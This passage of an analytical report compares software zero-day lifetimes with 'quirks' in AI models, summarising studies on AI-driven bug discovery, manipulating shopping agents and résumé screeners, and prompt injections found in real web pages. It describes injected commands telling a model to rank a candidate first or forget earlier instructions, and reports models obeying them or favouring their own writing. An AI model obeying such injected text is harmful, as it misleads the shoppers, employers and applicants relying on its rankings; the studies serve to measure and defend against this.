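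To estimate rediscovery, the RAND team imagined a stockpile that collects new flaws and whose owner, at the end of each period, discards any that others have found and published. The median share discarded was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 5.7% for one-year periods. Treating the full 14 years as a single period raised the share to 40%.

The annual figure of 5.7% looks low, because the average lifetime implies that about 13% of exploits should become public each year. One possible reason is that 5.7% is the median across years. A few years in which many more exploits became public could shorten the average lifetime without changing the median much.

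Programmers also removed some flaws by accident while rewriting code for other reasons. Nobody had reported these flaws as security problems, and the exploits still worked on older versions. Threatpost adds that exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. This is consistent with exploits expiring sooner when more people know about them, but the average is based on about eight exploits, or 4% of the collection.

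Logan Brown, the chief executive of Exodus, told Motherboard that the RAND lifetimes did not match his experience, and put the average shelf life at about one year, with a range of one month to three years. Brown sells exploits to customers, so more people know about his exploits than about those of a group that mostly builds its own. He also pointed out that the security industry had grown quickly in the preceding five years, while RAND's data went back to 2002.

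*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public bug records to count flaws that more than one party had reported. A joint presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues reports that 268 of the 2,649 flaws in the sample (10.1%) had duplicates. The rate was 2.4% for the encryption library OpenSSL, 6.2% for Chrome, 17.1% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The researchers estimated an overall rate of 10% to 15%, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 6%.

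Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș studied real attacks in *Before We Knew It* (2012) and found that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure in a review of AI's effect on software flaws.

| Source | What it covers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon | 207 exploits held by a private group | Time until the flaw is public | Average of 6.9 years |
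| Ablon | The same exploits, as a stockpile | Share that others find and publish in a year | Median of 5.7% |
| Motherboard | Brown's experience as a seller | Shelf life | About 1 year |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,649 flaws in public bug records | Share with a duplicate report | 10.1% |
| Bilge and Dumitraș | Attacks on real computers | Time from first attack to disclosure | Average of 312 days |

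Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each source covers. RAND studied exploits held by people who were trying to keep them secret and who looked for different kinds of flaws than researchers hoping to publish. Public bug records cover people who search popular products and report what they find, so they find the same flaws more often. The rediscovery rate in these records is also a lower bound, because repairing a flaw ends the period in which anyone else can independently find it.

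The attack data cover only exploits that were used and eventually detected. Using an exploit exposes it to detection, which probably shortens its life. The 312-day average also excludes attacks that remained secret, so the true figure could be much longer.

Of these measurements, the attack study's comes closest to the time to detection because it starts with first use. But it ends with public disclosure, and the maker may have known earlier. Software records can partly show how much earlier. The public system *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (CVE) gives each disclosed flaw an identifier, which a maker reserves after accepting a report. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the days between reservation and publication to measure how long the maker knew about a flaw before the public did. The cases described so far include no similar date for a model quirk.

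RAND also did not measure how often a hostile government secretly finds the same flaw, which was what worried critics of government stockpiles. Clary notes that the data show only how often flaws become public. The headphone seller similarly can't tell whether a rival has quietly copied the sentence, since doing so leaves no public record.

### What AI changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, received access through an initiative called Project Glasswing. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* lists some of the flaws the model found, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. It also criticises Anthropic for publishing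 the model's successes without its rate of false alarms. Independent firms later confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed, according to Lbath and colleagues.

The change was sudden for Firefox. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. With access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anyone hoarding one of those bugs could no longer exploit it against users who had updated.

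Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records across the industry from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among flaws whose code they could date, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. The records showed no sign that the supply of flaws was running out. They credited 10,326 different people or organisations with finding flaws, up from 3,987. First-time finders received 70% of the credits.

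These numbers allow a rough estimate of how the lifetimes RAND measured have changed. If old flaws are being found 6 to 11 times as often, and the number still hidden has not changed much, each one is 6 to 11 times as likely to be found on any given day. An average life of 6.9 years would shrink to about 8 to 14 months. This estimate could easily be wrong. Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of the others, and AI may be finding the easy flaws and missing the best-hidden ones. The share due to AI is also uncertain, because few records name the tool that found a flaw. A better estimate would need data from another private stockpile like the one RAND studied.

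Discovery of software flaws has sped up more than repair. In a sample of Zero Day Initiative cases, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. Among flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication, the median delay before the US government listed them as exploited stayed at 2 to 5 days. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up with the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale.

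### Duplicate finds

The clearest case of rediscovery in 2026 involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues. It belonged to a group of flaws known as PHP2Shell, and every PHP version of the past decade contained at least one of them (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Attackers first tried to exploit these flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

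A constant hazard rate describes such a case badly, because finds can be rare for years and then cluster when a new tool reaches many people at once. The usual practice of giving a maker 90 days to prepare a fix relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. Linux maintainers no longer assume this for bugs found with AI models, and now ask people to treat any such bug as already public.

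Experiments suggest that AI systems often find the same flaws, but not reliably. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave AI systems source files containing flaws that other AI systems had already found. The systems could rediscover most of the flaws, but not in a single run. Repeating the search helped, and dividing the same number of attempts among different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the relevant file for each of six flaws connected with Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

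A secret that one prompt to a popular model can reveal is worth very little. Vlcek argues this about software, because everyone who asks the same few models gets the same finds. He believes that this makes the remaining exclusive flaws more valuable, and cites the rise in broker prices as evidence. But prices may also have risen because phones are better defended or governments have more money to spend, so they are weak evidence about how often flaws are rediscovered.

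### From a patch or a rumour to an exploit

A patch reveals roughly where the flaw was, so attackers can compare the old and new code and then attack people who have not updated. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built 8 working exploits from them without human help. It also produced 8 full exploit chains from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret.

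Models that anyone can download can do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report on Firefox fixes that were public in the source code but had not yet reached users. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Public disclosure in software can therefore help attackers who read a fix before users have the update.

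A developer quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) found that AI agents could find a flaw well before its fix was public, given only a rough idea of what it concerned. Castellucci did the same with the bar-room boast, but that took expertise. Cheap agents worsen Arrow's paradox for anyone selling a zero-day, because almost any description that would interest a buyer may now be enough to find the flaw.

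Rivals can use a published model quirk sooner than attackers can use a published software flaw, because they don't have to build an exploit first. The headphone sentence already works as written, so rivals can paste it into their listings the same afternoon. The developer may need months to respond.

### How far the comparison holds

Finding a zero-day in a phone takes rare skill, but anyone can query a shopping assistant, and thousands of sellers have a reason to. Sellers who ask the same AI tool to improve their listings may receive the same sentence. People should therefore rediscover model quirks faster than they rediscovered RAND's exploits. This shortens the time to detection, but probably not by much, because the software studies counted second finders who told the maker or the public, while a rival seller who finds the sentence will usually copy it.

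It is also harder to tell with AI models than with software whether two people have found the same flaw. Two researchers who report an identical error in a line of PHP plainly have. But if one seller writes that nine in ten buyers keep the headphones, another writes that 90% would buy them again, and both sentences work on a model, the sellers may have exploited one quirk or two. Ablon suggests that low rediscovery may mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case repairing one gives little protection. If models respond to very many phrasings, a developer could learn of one and remain unaware of the rest, so each would take longer to detect.

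In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) drew on a workshop of security, AI and legal experts to compare AI weaknesses with ordinary software flaws. They point out that people often disagree about what counts as a weakness in an AI system. Wearing sunglasses makes facial recognition harder, for instance, but few would call it an attack. The same doubt applies to good copywriting, and it can delay detection. A rival who sees the headphone listing may not realise there is anything to report, and a developer who receives the report may dismiss it as ordinary marketing.

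A quirk may also be hard to fix. Musser and colleagues explain that removing a weakness can require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at other tasks, and is sometimes impossible. They therefore expect companies to leave some systems running with known weaknesses. The difficulty of repair directly lengthens the wait between detection and a working countermeasure. It probably also lengthens the time to detection, because a finder who expects no repair has less reason to report a quirk, and a developer who can't repair a quirk has less reason to look for it.

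RAND found that rewriting code could accidentally remove a flaw nobody had noticed, and models change more often and less predictably than most software. Musser and colleagues call some AI weaknesses "highly ephemeral" for this reason. If an update ends an exploit that the developer never knew about, its time to detection can't be measured. A study of detected exploits would omit it, much as the attack study omitted attacks that nobody noticed.

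Some quirks work on models from several developers, as Wang found with sales language. A zero-day usually affects one product, and even the PHP flaws, which affected most of the web, had one group of maintainers who could fix them. More users and companies might notice a shared quirk, so the first developer to learn of it should do so sooner. The other developers may not, because a company that quietly retrains its own model has no obvious reason to tell its competitors.

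An exploit's legality can lengthen or shorten the time to detection. Breaking into somebody's phone is usually a crime, so users of software exploits have to hide, and the police and victims have a reason to look for them. Rewording a true sentence is mostly legal, so nobody investigates it and detection takes longer. But people can also discuss a legal trick openly, teach it and put it in a sales brochure, where a developer can read about it. The first effect is likely to be stronger for the headphone seller, who would lose money by being open, while the second may well be stronger for a job applicant with a video channel.

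Attacks on software also leave different evidence from attacks on AI models. A zero-day may crash a program or install malicious code, and investigators can search old records for that code once they know what it looks like. They can search for hidden instructions in a similar way, but not for visible tuning, which therefore takes longer to detect.

It is unclear whether any broker buys model quirks. Vlcek and RAND give prices only for software exploits, and quirks would be difficult to trade. An intelligence agency can use one phone exploit against many targets, but a headphone seller's quirk is valuable mainly to other headphone sellers, and an update could remove it before the second monthly payment. Without a broker, finders who can't use a quirk themselves have fewer ways to earn money by keeping it secret, which makes publication more attractive and shortens the time to detection.

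The lack of brokers also removes one way for secrets to leak. Clary notes that RAND's figures leave out theft, although outsiders had by then obtained and published hacking tools belonging to American intelligence agencies. A single leak can expose every exploit in a stockpile. Model quirks are more likely to be scattered among sellers who each know one or two, so a developer would learn of at most a few from any single theft.

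## Experiments on what a quirk earns and how sharing erodes it

The headphone example used invented figures for the seller's extra $2,000 a month and for how fast it shrank as rivals copied the sentence, but researchers have measured both effects in mock shops, simulated hiring rounds and AI search engines. Most of the models they tested came out in 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors, so the experiments are better evidence that such gains exist than of how large they are now.

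### A mock shop with shuffled shelves

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES. An AI agent receives a screenshot of eight products, in two rows of four, and a request to pick a good one for a typical person. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 models that are now old.

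The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products, changed prices, ratings and review counts at random, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random listings. Good products were no more likely than bad ones to appear in the top row, so any extra sales there came from the position.

They then fitted a conditional logit model, which economists use to study choices among several options. It gives each product a score:

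V = position effect + label effect + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ (rating) + β₃ ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The chance that the agent picks a product is e^V for that product divided by the sum of e^V over all eight.

If a feature adds b to the score, the seller can multiply the price by e^(−b/β₁) and still sell as often. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 and β₁ is −1.623, so the price could rise by a factor of e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.13, which is a 113% increase. The equivalent increase was 91% with GPT-4.1 and only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 are rough, because few of the random price changes were as big as a doubling.

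Column preferences also varied by model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. A seller who could control position would still need to know which model the shopper was using.

An instruction to ignore position made no significant difference with Claude or GPT-4.1, and weakened Gemini's preference for the top row by about a third. An instruction to ignore position and prioritise price had a larger effect on what a quirk is worth, because it more than tripled the price coefficient for every model. Some position bias remained. If a wording is worth 20% of the price to Claude by default, and its effect on the score stayed the same, it would be worth only about 6% to an agent told to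 prioritise price.

### What a rewritten title earns

Sellers usually can't choose which row they appear in, but they write their own listings. For each category, Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random and asked GPT-4.1 to improve the product's title for the buying agent without inventing features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after.

The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the rewrite made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 pairings of category and model. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9.0 points for a toothpaste to 23.6 for a phone cover, both with Gemini. Chance alone would make about one of the 24 pairings look significant.

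One of the successes was a mousepad whose new title mostly rearranged facts from the old one, moving "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. The mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and 5.3 with Claude, but by a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini. Human shoppers might also find the new title clearer, so a model quirk may explain only part of the gain.

Suppose AI agents buy 2,000 pairs of headphones a month in the seller's category, and the seller makes $20 profit on each sale. One percentage point of market share is then worth $400 a month. The average gains come to about $1,080 a month with Claude, $2,260 with GPT-4.1 and $1,930 with Gemini, so the assumed $2,000 was plausible for a seller of this size. By the earlier formula for the value of silence, these gains are worth between $9,000 and $18,800 in total. A gain as large as the phone cover's would be worth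 $9,440 a month.

The researchers told GPT-4.1 how often the buying agent chose each competitor, which is information an ordinary seller lacks. A determined seller could get similar figures by renting the same model and running a mock shop. The seller could also try many titles and keep the best, whereas the experiment tried only one per product.

Price experiments by Buecheler and colleagues offer another way to value wording. They had an AI write twelve truthful versions of one product description, all with the same facts and sales claims. With GPT-4o, the versions were worth between 2.3% and 8.0% of the price. On $130 headphones, the best version would let the seller charge about $7 more than the worst without losing sales, which comes to about $2,200 a month for a seller of 300 pairs a month.

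The keep-or-return sentence itself was worth 22.3% of the price with GPT-4o, 9.3% with Claude Haiku, 7.6% with Claude Sonnet and 1.6% with GPT-4o mini. It was worth nothing with Llama 3.3 70B or Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of writing text. Part of this variation reflects how sensitive each model is to price, but the headphone seller would still earn much more through some assistants than others.

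A deployer can also strengthen a quirk by accident. When Buecheler and colleagues gave Jev the product information as structured data instead of ordinary text, the value of a strong popularity claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% of the price.

### Manipulated résumés in pools of ten

None of these experiments let a second seller use the same trick. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of manipulators. They asked a model to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job after adding a sentence to one or more of them. The sentence either praised the candidate without adding any qualification or told the model to rank the candidate first.

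The researchers began with ten equally qualified candidates. On DeepSeek-V3.2, a lone manipulator rose by 4.2 places with the praise and 4.1 with the command. On GPT-4o-mini, the gains were 0.6 and 2.4 places. The largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, because the average starting rank in a pool of ten is 5.5. Either sentence therefore took the candidate almost to the top on DeepSeek.

In a second pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. On DeepSeek, the command raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places on average. A candidate who starts behind all five of the more experienced ones can rise only about seven places, so the command usually put the less experienced candidate ahead of people with twice the experience. Praise raised the less experienced candidates by 3.0 places on DeepSeek and had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini.

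The gains shrank steadily as more of the equally qualified candidates manipulated their résumés. On DeepSeek, the share of trials in which a manipulated résumé moved up at all fell from about 86% to near zero by the time roughly 80% of the pool was manipulating. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with the command, but praise produced little gain to begin with.

Some of this decline is arithmetic, since ten candidates who all manipulate can't all move up in a ranking of ten. But arithmetic alone would not bring the success rate close to zero when 80% of candidates manipulate. If the eight manipulators always beat the two honest candidates and otherwise kept their original order, about two-thirds of the manipulators would still gain at least one place. The much lower rate on DeepSeek suggests that the model largely stopped responding to the sentence once most résumés contained it.

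These results fit the theory that a finder should keep a trick from direct rivals, but that most job applicants lose little by sharing one. Suppose an applicant posts a video and 5% of all applicants copy it. In a pool of ten, an average of 0.45 candidates among the other nine would then know the trick. If each extra user moves the applicant down half a place, as the arithmetic implies, the applicant loses about 0.2 of the four places gained from the trick.

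The experiment leaves out much of real hiring. It covered one job, one résumé template and two short sentences, with no recruiter who might spot the manipulation and reject the applicant. Every manipulator in a pool used the same sentence, so the results don't show what happens when rivals find different tricks. It also tested older models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and DeepSeek has since released V4.

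### When competitors optimise too

Website owners have a similar problem, because an AI search engine can cite only a few pages prominently. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a page makes such an engine cite it earlier. It used more than 1,900 queries about products, games, books, news and other subjects. The rewrites used legitimate methods, such as adding statistics, simplifying the language or putting a summary at the top.

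With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement in ranking, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best method, adding a summary, moved a retail product up 0.36 places on average. It left 61% of products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. By contrast, placing the product first in the material given to the model moved it up 2.77 places.

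These results are a reason for caution about the larger gains in ACES. Puerto and colleagues applied general recipes, while GPT-4.1 in the mock shop used sales data to tailor each title to a particular buying agent. That difference in method may explain part of the gap, and it suggests that general advice about writing for AI is worth much less than knowing what sways a particular model.

Puerto and colleagues then let between one and ten competitors use the same method. For each of the two best methods, the average gain per user fell steadily as more competitors used it, and approached zero when everyone did. Both were ordinary editing techniques, so this decline doesn't depend on hidden text or commands.

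In a newer test, *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to slow the decline. They trained a model to read all five pages competing for a query and choose a combination of up to 15 rewriting methods for one of them. They measured how much of the AI's answer drew on that page, giving extra weight to earlier sentences. When nobody optimised, a page scored about 20, which is an equal share among five.

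With the trained model's help, a page scored 32.6 when its four competitors were unedited. Its score did not fall significantly when one competitor had optimised by other means, and fell by only 11.4% when all four had. Pages that used a single method did worse, dropping below 20 when all four competitors optimised.

| Experiment | Competing for | Gain for a lone user | When most or all rivals optimise |
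|---|---|---|---|
| Baxi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rank among 10 résumés | About 4 places | Success rate near zero |
| Puerto and colleagues, best method for retail, GPT-4o-mini | Citation rank among 10 products | 0.36 places | Gain near zero |
| Sourirajan and colleagues, best single method, gpt-oss-120b | Share of an answer based on 5 pages | 3.4 points | Below an equal share |
| Sourirajan and colleagues, trained model, gpt-oss-120b | Share of an answer based on 5 pages | 12.6 points | About 9 points above an equal share |

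The competitors in the last row were using weaker methods, so it is only an apparent exception to saturation. Nobody tested five pages that all had the trained model's help. Five pages can't each take 29% of an answer, so the advantage would have to disappear if everyone bought the same tool. The experiment does show that after one trick leaks, a seller can stay ahead for a while by switching to others that rivals use less.

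Sourirajan and colleagues' experiment also suggests that leaking an exploit to a second user may reduce the first user's gain by less than the half assumed in the earlier headphone example. One optimising rival out of four made no detectable difference, probably because the rival was using a different method. Copying the exact sentence should reduce the gain more than competing with a different one.

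Part of the loss falls on people who don't optimise. An unedited page averaged 18.0 across the levels of competition, down from 20.0 when nobody optimised.

Some of the trained model's success may also come from changing what the pages say. An AI judge scored unedited pages 8.3 for faithfulness to the original text and optimised pages 4.9. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that this score can't distinguish invented material from accurate additions. If much of it was invented, the seller would risk a legal claim as well as losing the trick.

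*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends testing every method with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of documents optimised, and measuring the effect on the documents that weren't optimised. Tests with a single optimiser, such as the title rewrites in ACES, can't predict what happens when a method becomes common.

### Résumés in the model's own style

An applicant can benefit from a quirk without hiding anything or giving the model a command. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models prefer résumé summaries they wrote themselves. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then compared it with the original and chose which was stronger.

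After adjustment for measurable differences in writing quality, the larger models picked their own summary more often than the human one by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, equivalent to choosing its own summary 91% of the time. The three models compared with human judges also chose their own summaries in cases where the judges preferred the original.

Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring by simulating shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates' résumés, one with a human summary and one with the model's, and four of the ten were selected for interviews. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. A real pool wouldn't contain the same candidate twice, so differences in experience would probably make the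 summary matter less.

Using the same model as the employer seems less important than using some capable model. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama 3.3's after the quality adjustment, but these gaps are small compared with those for human writing. Human annotators' judgments gave weaker evidence that any model favoured its own summaries over another model's.

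Applicants would gain little by keeping this quirk secret, because many already use AI to polish their résumés without knowing about it, and their advantage over each other disappears if they all do it. The more valuable secret would be which model a particular employer uses.

Employers can also weaken the quirk without waiting for the developer. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the summary reduced the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. Letting two small models vote alongside the main one reduced it to 30 and 23 points, respectively. Some of the improvement from voting may be noise from the small models, which are worse at judging résumés. All the models in this study are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

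### When the shop profits too

In the simulation by Affonso, the shop can profit from the assistant's biases too, because it decides how far its rankings depend on sellers' payments and how far on quality. The simulated assistant scored each product as follows:

score = α × quality − β × price + bias

The bias term rewarded a good position, an endorsement label, a tuned description and a decoy product that made the target look better. Affonso used the ACES results to set the position effects at 8 to 10 times the effect of differences in quality and price.

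When only the shop learned from experience, it learned to favour sellers who paid for prominence, and shoppers were 27.0% worse off. Most of the harm came from position bias. When that was the only bias switched on and the shop and sellers both learned, shoppers were 29.4% worse off, compared with 37.1% in the full simulation. With only the bias towards tuned descriptions switched on, shoppers were 10.3% better off.

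Affonso also fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Their tuning helped shoppers as long as payments counted for no more than two-thirds of the ranking. When payments alone decided the order, the tuning made shoppers 69.2% worse off.

The strength of the position effect is an assumption, and much of the result depends on it. In ACES the top row was worth more than six times as much with Claude Sonnet 4 as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so one setting can't represent every assistant. The formula also has no penalty for advertising, whereas in ACES a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. A shop that had to label paid positions would probably earn less from them than the simulated one did.

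### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still have quirks. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on real web searches for products, hotels and research papers. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

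Every model favoured some sites over others, and mostly the same ones. All 12 preferred Walmart, for example, but only two preferred Target. A product that met one fewer requirement than its competitor still won about 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and its competitor came from a disfavoured one. When the sites were swapped, it won only about 2% of the time.

Song and colleagues also took the same items and changed only the site named as their source. Every model chose the items more often under a preferred name. This preference may have some basis in merit, since a shopper may be able to infer something about delivery or returns from a site's name. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so making models more capable doesn't seem to remove the quirk.

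A seller could exploit this by listing products on a favoured site. Rivals would see the listing immediately and could copy it, which makes the exploit hard to hoard. The exploit could still be profitable for a while if joining the site is slow or expensive.

A listing's position on the page also still affects whether AI shopping agents inspect it. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, though the effect was weaker than in humans. They inspected listings in the middle least.

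These two studies replicate the general finding that irrelevant features sway AI shoppers. They don't repeat the experiments on rewritten titles or saturation, and the evidence on both still comes from older models.

### How an update can end an exploit

The update to Gemini 2.5 Flash that reversed the model's preferred row also made the preference much stronger. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, the odds of selection in the favoured row were about 7% higher with the preview version and about 80% higher with the official version.

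Market shares also shifted a great deal. One Fitbit watch lost 25.1 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6, although the listings had not changed. Both losses are larger than the largest gain from rewriting a title. Different products also became the most popular office lamp and toilet paper. A seller who lost sales that day would have struggled to tell whether a favourite wording had stopped working or the new model chose another brand more often.

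The models were fairly stable between updates. When the researchers repeated their tests in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed, but Gemini's preference for the top row had grown stronger. The risk from updates therefore comes mostly in jumps, when a developer releases a new version or a deployer switches to one. The steady monthly hazard rate in the earlier formula is an average over these jumps.

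That average could be high. Suppose a deployer changes models every six months, and a profitable wording has an even chance of surviving each change. Updates alone would then add about 0.12 a month to the hazard rate, instead of the 0.05 assumed for the headphone seller, and the value of silence would fall from $16,700 to about $10,800. The even chance is a guess, because the before-and-after comparison covered positions and unmodified listings, not rewritten titles. Testing rewritten titles on successive models would give a better figure.

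An update is less of a problem for a seller who can test wordings automatically, because they can start looking for a replacement the same day. Someone who found one good sentence by chance may never find another.

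## Exploits found in deployed systems and how long they had been in use

Experiments can show how much an exploit could earn, but not how many people use it or for how long. Researchers have looked for exploits in archives of real web pages and résumés, while journalists, forum moderators and judges have exposed individual cases. Most of the exploits they found are hidden text, partly because it is the easiest kind to search for.

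### Instructions hidden in web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to forget earlier instructions. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers reviewed the matches and removed tutorials and news articles that only discussed the subject, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers, added 3,312 more, for a total of 15,387.

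In the Common Crawl data, about 8 pages in a million contained an injection. The other two services don't help to estimate prevalence, because the researchers queried them only for matching pages.

Few of the injections were related to profit. More than half (8,894) were meant to disrupt the AI system reading the page, and the most common wording was a request for random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a telltale word. Some injections had more than one purpose. Only 1,521, or about 10%, were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Of these, 1,040 promoted content or products, 502 were demands for positive reviews, and 48 promoted job candidates. A further 542 were demands that the AI cite the page as a source, nearly all from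 a single site.

Site owners had written most of the injections. In the Common Crawl data, 18% were in material that other people had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. These cases are closer to the headphone seller's, because the person who benefits doesn't run the site. Popular sites generally had fewer injections, but job-listing and shopping sites had higher rates even when they were fairly popular.

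Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections into 363 templates, each covering wordings that differed only slightly. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, which suggests a lot of copying, though some of the repetition came from site owners who put the same text on every page. For example, one template appeared on 1,463 pages on only two hosts. The template asking for random numbers appeared on 373 hosts, which is better evidence that people were copying each other.

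### How old the injections were

To see how long the injections had been there, Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (66%) |

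These percentages are not survival rates, because the researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and looked backwards, which missed every injection removed before then. Suppose 100 pages had an injection in October 2024. Over the next year, their owners removed 60 of them, and 20 other pages gained one. In October 2025, 60 pages would have an injection, and 40 of those (67%) would have had it a year earlier, but only 40% of the original 100 injections would have survived.

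The backward count depends on growth as well as removal. If the number of pages with an injection grows at a steady monthly rate g, and owners remove injections at a monthly rate h, then

share of pages at least t months old = e^(−(g + h)t)

The 12-month figure of 66% gives a g + h of about 0.035. If the total number of injections was constant, h was 0.035 and the average injection lasted about 29 months. The average was longer if the total was growing and shorter if it was shrinking. The archive data can't show which was the case.

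Khodayari and colleagues say Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections in Common Crawl between November 2025 and February 2026. If all injections had grown that fast throughout the previous year, at most a third of the pages could have been a year old, even if nobody had removed any. Either the growth was recent or it was confined to malicious injections.

The archive figures have two other weaknesses. Pages without an archived copy were often new, and if all of them were new, the 12-month share would fall from 66% to 59%. The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so a few owners who changed a whole site at once could have changed the percentages a lot.

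In January 2026, about three months after the original snapshot, Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages where the injection was in an ordinary page element, such as a paragraph. Of 4,608 such injections, 1,583 (34%) were gone or could not be found. If all 1,583 had been removed, the removal rate was about 0.14 a month, which implies an average life of seven months.

That estimate is probably too short for injections in general. Some sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page, although the researchers also checked by hand. The forward check also left out injections in HTTP headers, the metadata a server sends with a page. About half of all injections were in headers. These probably stay until someone reconfigures the server, so they are likely to last longer than injections in job advertisements and forum posts.

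Neither figure measures how long it took to detect an injection. When an employer takes down an advertisement because the job is filled, any injection in it is removed too, without the developer finding out about it.

### Few of the injections worked

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether AI models followed the injections. They chose 100 injections with different wordings and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%).

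Models obeyed the injected instructions most often, 3.9% of the time, when they received the page as plain text. The rate was 1.1% when they received the page's HTML and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. The HTML shows that the injected text is hidden, while in plain text it looks like part of the article. Small models given plain text obeyed 8% of the time. Closed models, such as OpenAI's, obeyed in 0.6% of trials across all formats and pointed out the injection in 25%.

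Some of the low rates reflect errors rather than resistance to the injections. About a quarter of the trials with the complete server response failed because the response was too long for the model. The trials also tested only summarising, and the sample covered injections of every kind, so it can't show how well the promotional ones worked.

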